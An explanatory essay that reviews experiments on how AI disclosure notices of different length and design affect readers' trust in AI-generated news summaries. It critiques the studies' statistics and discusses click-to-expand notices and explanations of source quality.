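A source list shows readers which articles a text came from, but not what the software did with them or whether an editor checked the result. Publishers can explain this in an AI disclosure, but they have to decide how much detail to give. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, by a team based mainly at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a research institute in Amsterdam, compared a one-line notice with one of about 60 words. Participants read short articles that ChatGPT had made from single news stories, so the texts were much like long one-article summaries.

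### Twelve articles and some tokens

The researchers chose six articles, three on politics and three on lifestyle, from outlets such as the BBC and CNN. They had GPT-4o write two versions of each, both 250 to 300 words long. They told it to make only very small changes to the original text for the low AI involvement version, while for the high involvement version it wrote a new article from the same source.

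The one-line notice on the lightly edited articles said that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". On the others, it said that AI had largely generated the article. The detailed notices listed the steps AI had helped with, said that a human had reviewed the text and that the publisher was committed to transparency, and gave an email address for reporting errors.

Forty students, researchers and other staff from around a research campus took part. Each read three sets of four articles, and each set was presented as the work of one invented news outlet. The first set never had notices. Of the other two, one contained lightly edited articles and the other mostly AI-written ones. About half of the participants saw one-line notices with these two sets, and the rest saw detailed ones. The researchers had told everyone to read the notices, but six people said afterwards that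 they had missed or skipped some, so the results exclude them. The published percentages imply that 16 of the remaining 34 saw one-line notices and 18 saw detailed ones.

After each article, people rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was on five-point scales. The three ratings add up to a trust score from 3 to 15. People then decided whether to spend a token to find out where the article came from. They believed their tokens were limited, but the supply was unlimited. At the end of each set, they rated the outlet in the same way and said whether they would subscribe to it.

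### Lower trust, but only in lifestyle articles

| | No notice | One-line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the outlet | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Articles on which people spent a token | 31% | 41% | 46% |

One-line notices did not visibly lower trust. With detailed notices, average trust in lifestyle articles fell by 0.76 points, but trust in political articles and in the outlet stayed practically the same. Trust scores differed little between articles that AI had edited and articles it had mostly written.

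The paper's conclusion that detailed notices reduce trust therefore depends on the lifestyle articles, which made up half of the articles. This is unexpected, since some earlier studies had found readers more sensitive to AI in political news. In the published statistics for the lifestyle articles, the comparison between one-line and detailed notices has the larger test statistic (2.83) but also the larger p-value (0.040, compared with 0.023). A larger test statistic should come with a smaller p-value, so one of these numbers may be an error.

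The fall in subscriptions is based on very few decisions, though it looks more dramatic. Without notices, 17 of 34 people would have subscribed. Each person then decided twice more, and they said yes in 14 of 32 decisions with one-line notices and 10 of 36 with detailed ones. The difference between no notices and detailed notices just misses statistical significance (p = 0.059). It is significant only for the mostly AI-written articles, where 4 of the 18 people who saw detailed notices would have subscribed (p = 0.046).

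A publisher choosing between a short notice and a long one needs a direct comparison of the two. The paper reports no such test for subscriptions, but the counts are enough for a rough one. The difference divided by its standard error is

$$z = \frac{0.438 - 0.278}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.438 \times 0.562}{32} + \dfrac{0.278 \times 0.722}{36}}} \approx 1.39$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17. Even that is generous, because it treats each person's two decisions as if two people had made them. (The paper's own test statistics for subscriptions come out exactly on the same assumption.)

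The two groups may also have differed from the start. The paper combines their answers for the first set, so it isn't clear how many of the 17 subscribers later saw each type of notice. If 9 of them were among the 16 people with one-line notices and 8 were among the 18 with detailed ones, subscriptions would have fallen from 56% to 44% in the first group and from 44% to 28% in the second. The drop would then have been only slightly larger with detailed notices than with one-line ones.

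### What the tokens measured

The researchers chose the token because earlier studies had treated interest in sources as a sign of distrust. If that is right, even the one-line notice did some harm. But someone who checks an article's sources after learning that AI helped with it may just be careful, which is desirable if the goal is for people to rely on summaries appropriately.

In the interviews, 22 people gave interest in the topic as a reason for spending at least one token, 19 mentioned trust, and only 4 mentioned AI. The main reason for keeping a token was lack of interest. The researchers accept that this weakens their assumption, and conclude that trust governed subscriptions but not source checking. Spending a token also revealed only the original outlet's logo and headline, not the article, so nobody could use it to check a fact.

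The notices may not have caused the increase. The set without notices always came first, and anyone who thought their tokens were limited had a reason to save them for later. Eight people said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Everyone also read twelve articles made from only six stories, so they must have seen some stories twice, and differences between the versions may have made them wonder about the source.

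The increase is patchy when broken down by type of article. (The figures for mostly AI-written political articles follow from the published averages.)

| Share of articles on which people spent a token | No notice | One-line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, lightly edited | 29% | 50% | 64% |
| Politics, mostly AI-written | 44% | 34% | 44% |
| Lifestyle, lightly edited | 32% | 31% | 39% |
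| Lifestyle, mostly AI-written | 18% | 50% | 36% |

Spending rose clearly for only two of the four types, the two that started lowest. It didn't rise at all for political articles written mostly by AI, where one might expect a notice to cause the most concern. The paper still concludes that high AI involvement made the differences more pronounced. With so few people, I would expect some of these numbers to change a lot if the experiment were repeated.

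### More words, and different ones

The detailed notices differed from the one-line notices in content as well as length. On the lightly edited articles, the one-line notice describes a single extra step before publication. The detailed notice mentions help with structure, language and "fact-check suggestions" at "various stages", so a reader could reasonably conclude that AI had done more. On the mostly AI-written articles, the detailed notice attributes "factual synthesis" to the software, which might worry readers. Both detailed notices also add a sentence about the publisher's principles, which some readers may have taken for public relations. Any of these differences could have lowered trust, regardless of length.

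The wording of a label alone can affect how credible people find a message. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which people found messages labelled as AI-generated less credible than those labelled as AI-assisted or AI-influenced. Researchers have to add the parts of a long notice one at a time to find out which ones help or harm.

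Trusting News, an American nonprofit that advises newsrooms, did this with Benjamin Toff, who also co-wrote the paper on the source-list experiment. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes the test, in which 3,995 Americans read one of four stories from an invented news organisation. Some saw no label, and some saw a label stating that the organisation had not used AI. The rest were told that it had used AI. More detailed versions of this notice added first how it had used AI, then that a human had reviewed the work, and finally why it had used AI.

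In the American test, confidence in the organisation was highest with no label or with the "no AI" label. Among people who saw an AI label, both confidence and comfort with the label rose with the amount of detail. The Dutch study found the opposite, but its clear drop was in ratings of lifestyle articles. It found almost no change in trust in the outlet, which is closer to what the Americans rated. The American test deserves more weight because it had over a hundred times as many people and tested the parts of the notice separately.

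More detail did not fully restore the trust lost because of the label. Trusting News concludes that people reacted more strongly to learning about the AI than to any reassurance that followed. The extra detail mainly helped people who generally trusted the news and people who knew how journalists work. Labels also damage these groups' confidence most, as in Toff and Simon's experiment.

### Ten newsrooms and their readers

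Trusting News also worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that already used AI, some of them for story summaries. The newsrooms put notices on real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, 30% said more likely and 28% said neither, according to WVXU (2026), a public radio station in Cincinnati. Most of the notices were detailed and mentioned that a journalist had checked the text.

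The 42% is a poor guide to readers in general, because people with strong feelings about AI had more reason to answer. Four in five respondents had a university degree, a third had never used an AI tool, and 30% thought newsrooms should never use AI.

A second experiment, with 2,008 Americans, tested notices on AI-assisted summaries and translations of real articles from *USA Today* and Swissinfo. Trust in the news organisation was slightly lower with the notice on summaries, but the difference wasn't significant. The notice on translations made practically no difference. In the first experiment, notices about transcribing interviews and analysing documents had both lowered trust by a small but significant amount.

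People may regard a summary as a harmless use of AI, but the second experiment also used familiar outlets and linked to their AI policies, so it can't show which change made the difference. The summaries also covered single articles and were published by the outlet that had reported the story. A cluster summary from a technology company often doesn't come from a newsroom that reported the story, and its notice might do more harm.

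In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) had 683 people judge news with notices that named different tasks done by AI. The preprint reports negative effects for every kind of notice, unlike experiments in which some uses of AI had no such effect. The effects varied with readers' politics and with what they knew and thought about AI.

Many people say that fact-checking would reassure them, including 43% of UK adults in the Ipsos survey of spring 2025. But 78% in that survey also preferred online news written by humans, and fact-checking doesn't change who wrote the text. The question was also about output that someone had actually checked, whereas a notice can only claim that someone did. The detailed notices in the Dutch study promised human review but did not increase trust. In the American test, labels that mentioned review did better than a bare AI label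 but worse than no label.

### Wanting detail and skipping it

After the Dutch experiment, the researchers showed all 34 participants both kinds of notice and asked which they preferred. Twenty-two chose the detailed notice, 11 the one-line notice, and one said it depended on how much AI had done. Those who preferred the detailed notice liked that it described the separate steps and gave an address for reporting errors. One participant doubted that their mother would understand what a final AI "layer" was.

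American surveys find the same demand. *What U.S. audiences want newsrooms to disclose about their AI use*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that 94% of more than 6,000 people who answered surveys by ten news organisations in 2024 wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. Trusting News surveyed 2,000 Americans and found that people preferred specific notices to vague ones.

The Dutch researchers call this a trade-off between trust and transparency, because people preferred the kind of notice that seemed to lower their trust. That preference is reasonable, just as a buyer can want to see a full list of a used car's faults and still offer less after reading it. But people compared the notices in an interview about AI disclosure, where thoroughness looks like a virtue. Six of them expected readers to skip the long version, and some compared it to the cookie notices that people accept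 unread. Joy Mayer, the founder of Trusting News, similarly warned that identical notices on every story "become noise".

The team had also tracked people's eyes while they read. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, report these results separately, but they come from the same people and articles, so they are not independent support for the trust results. Usable recordings exist for 30 people:

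| Average per article | No notice | One-line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time the gaze rested on the text (apparently in seconds) | 53.5 | 58.7 | 49.5 |
| Jumps from one point to another | 208 | 222 | 187 |

The differences between one-line and detailed notices are significant. There was little change in pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, or in people's ratings of how hard the reading was.

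Prajod and colleagues think a one-line notice creates an information gap. Readers learn that AI was involved but not how, so they search the article for signs of it. Readers who had to guess who wrote the research abstracts discussed earlier reacted similarly. In their view, a detailed notice would close the gap and let people read normally.

The explanation fits the one-line notices better than the detailed ones. A detailed notice is about 40 words longer than a one-line notice, yet people who saw a detailed notice spent less time on the notice and article together than they had spent on an article alone. They must have read something faster or less thoroughly. Perhaps they skimmed the notice, or lost interest in the article once they knew how much AI had done, and in that case the lower figures are no advantage. The groups were also small enough for a few slow readers to affect the results.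 The analysis apparently treats about 240 readings as independent, although they all came from the same 30 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Details on demand

Fifteen of the 34 Dutch readers, including 8 of the 11 who preferred the one-line notice, suggested a short notice with an icon or link that opens a longer explanation. People could then look into the subjects they cared about and ignore the rest. Prajod (2026) argues in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* that such designs "resolve the core tension" between informing readers and losing their trust. This is a hypothesis, since the Dutch experiment did not include such a notice.

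*USA Today* already uses something similar. Its "Key Points" summaries have a label saying that AI assisted and an "i" icon that reveals the full notice. In the second Trusting News experiment, over 80% of people noticed a label in the sidebar or below the article, but only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the mouse over the right spot. Only 26% of those shown translations noticed this hidden label, which implies about 62% for summaries if the two groups were the same size.

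Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, had 32 people try four kinds of notice that explained what the journalist and the AI had each done: a short text, two timelines and a chatbot with a menu of questions. People found the chatbot the most informative but the hardest to understand. They often ranked the text last, and one person thought it looked like "a legal disclaimer". The most popular notice was a timeline of tasks that showed details when people hovered over it with the mouse, but nine people missed that feature even though the researchers had asked them to evaluate the notices.

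The design of the notice also changed how much people thought humans and AI had contributed. On articles that AI had mostly written, the task timeline made human involvement seem greater than the plain text did. On mostly human articles, a timeline with pictures of a person and a robot made the AI's part seem larger. Kusters and colleagues did not measure trust, so their results can't show whether any of these notices would avoid a loss of trust.

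Trusting News suggests that a notice that readers have to click may be a "happy medium", because it provides the information without attracting "unwanted attention". But if trust holds up because half of the readers never see the notice, the publisher has avoided the problem by not telling those readers. Prajod worries that long notices that nobody reads could become dark patterns, designs that serve a company at its users' expense. A hidden notice carries the same risk.

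A better version would show the most important fact and put the rest behind the icon. For a cluster summary, that fact is probably whether anyone checked the text. The EU's AI Act also makes this distinction, exempting text from disclosure if a human editor has reviewed it. The Dutch readers wanted more than that, and 24 of the 34 thought governments should regulate AI disclosure in news.

Some of their other ideas would work less well for summaries. One was a bar showing what percentage of an article came from AI. Software wrote the whole summary of the warehouse fire using only facts that reporters had found, so the bar could defensibly show either 100% or 0%. Another was a label for articles made without AI, but in the American test such a label did not raise readers' confidence compared with no label.

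### Explaining the evidence instead of the process

These notices all describe how a publisher made a text, but not whether that particular text is any good. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested explanations of how good individual software-generated answers to questions were. Participants saw two answers to the same question, one of which the researchers had deliberately made worse, and chose the one they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

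One kind of explanation listed the passages behind the answer, another linked each statement to its passage, and the third described how much of the topic the answer covered. The worse answers came with a warning, for example that the answer had no traceable source or that it might miss important points. The second of these warnings also named the missing subject.

Without explanations, people trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. With explanations, they did so in 165. In 69 cases, someone switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links from each statement to its source produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages 23, and notes on coverage 19, but each kind of explanation came with different questions, so we can't use these numbers to rank them.

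The improvement is large but unsurprising, because the explanations made it fairly obvious which answer was worse. More surprisingly, people still did not prefer the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Their comments show that they often favoured an answer because it was clearer or gave practical advice. Some dismissed citations when the question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. The sample is also narrow, since only 21 people took part and six of them supplied 180 of the comparisons.

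Still, Łajewska and Balog found that their explanations moved trust towards the answers that deserved it, an effect the studies of AI notices did not measure. This is closer to appropriate reliance than raising trust in every text equally, which would help a careless publisher as much as a careful one.

A news app could try the same with cluster summaries. Below the generative summary of the warehouse fire, it might warn that the articles disagree about the locked exits and that the summary gives only one side. That would help a reader more than learning that AI was used. But to produce the warning, the software would first have to detect that the summary left out the owner's denial, and it could then add the denial to the summary instead.
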